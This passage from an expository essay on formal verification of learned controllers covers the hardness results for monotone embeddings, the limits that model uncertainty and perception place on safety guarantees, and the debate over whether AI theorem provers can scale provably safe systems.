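After one swing, the box is about 300 times as wide as it was at the start. Strong damping would reduce this growth, but a robot's legs also swing back and forth, so they could cause the same problem.

The hardness results imply that, unless P equals NP, any embedding into a monotone system must be imprecise or hard to compute for some systems. For a monotone system with a highest starting state and a highest disturbance, one simulated run is enough to check safety up to a given time. If an embedding could always be computed efficiently and always gave the right answer, one run would also solve the NP-complete problem of Bournez and colleagues.

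The theorem for controllers requires the controller to be monotone too, meaning that its command may never fall when a state variable rises. Ordinary feedback does the opposite, since a cart should brake harder as it gets closer to the wall or moves towards it faster. Constant full braking would meet the requirement, but it would leave a learning agent no choice of action.

### Limits that computing power does not remove

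Even with unlimited computing power, a formal guarantee would need a model that covers the real system. An engineer can always widen the model's error bounds, but this reduces performance. If the cart might be on ice, with a tenth of its normal braking power, its highest safe speed two metres from the wall falls from 2 metres per second to 0.63. If the brakes might not work at all, it has to stand still. A model that allows for everything leaves no safe action, so someone has to decide which possibilities to exclude, based on evidence about the world.

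The same applies to perception. When the agent can't observe the full state, Krasowski and colleagues suggest methods such as particle filters. These estimate the state from a finite number of guesses, so they don't by themselves give a hard bound on the error. As with the taxiing aircraft, more computing power can help analyse a model of the camera, but it doesn't help show that the model includes every image the camera may record.

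Some safety requirements are also hard to specify formally. It is much easier to write a formula for "keep the density below 40" than for "don't frighten the person next to the robot". A learned classifier can replace the missing formula, but the proof then covers only the classifier's output, which may be wrong.

### Will automated reasoning make proofs scale?

Some researchers expect AI to overcome the difficulty of producing proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. A powerful AI could therefore search for proofs without anyone having to trust it, because a small, simple program would check the result. They also suggest that AI could extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which would be easier to verify.

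*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a proof. The proof holds relative to the model. Because the model may include uncertainty, the result can be a bound on the probability of harm.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal proofs will give strong guarantees about the physical world. The proofs would require detailed models of very complex things, such as human biology, and precise measurements of the starting conditions, which better theorem provers would not supply.

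This objection is convincing where harm depends on details that are hard to model, such as how sweets move inside an open bag, but much weaker where a rough bound is enough. The shield for the six-joint robot arm relies on how fast a person can move and how quickly the arm can stop, not on what the person is thinking. Automated reasoning is therefore most likely to extend guarantees to large systems with simple, well-understood physics, such as a warehouse full of robot arms.

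AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, but verification is still computationally hard. Bournez and colleagues show that proving a network safe for every input is coNP-complete, even with four neurons per layer. Most complexity theorists believe that such problems do not always have short proofs. If so, some safe networks have no short proof of safety for even a perfect theorem prover to find, and some trained networks may be among them. The cart-pole certificate took about 3 million regions to verify, and translating those regions into a formal language would not reduce their number.

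Theorem provers could help more when numerical tools miss a short argument. The freeway calculation needs one evaluation, while training a certificate took 151,001 samples. A prover might find more arguments like this, suggest formulas for certificates, or discover coordinates in which a system is monotone. It could also check the verification software itself and prevent errors like the one in DITL, which left a large part of the state space unchecked. These gains are plausible but have not yet been demonstrated for learned controllers, whose largest proofs so far come from bound propagation and set calculations.
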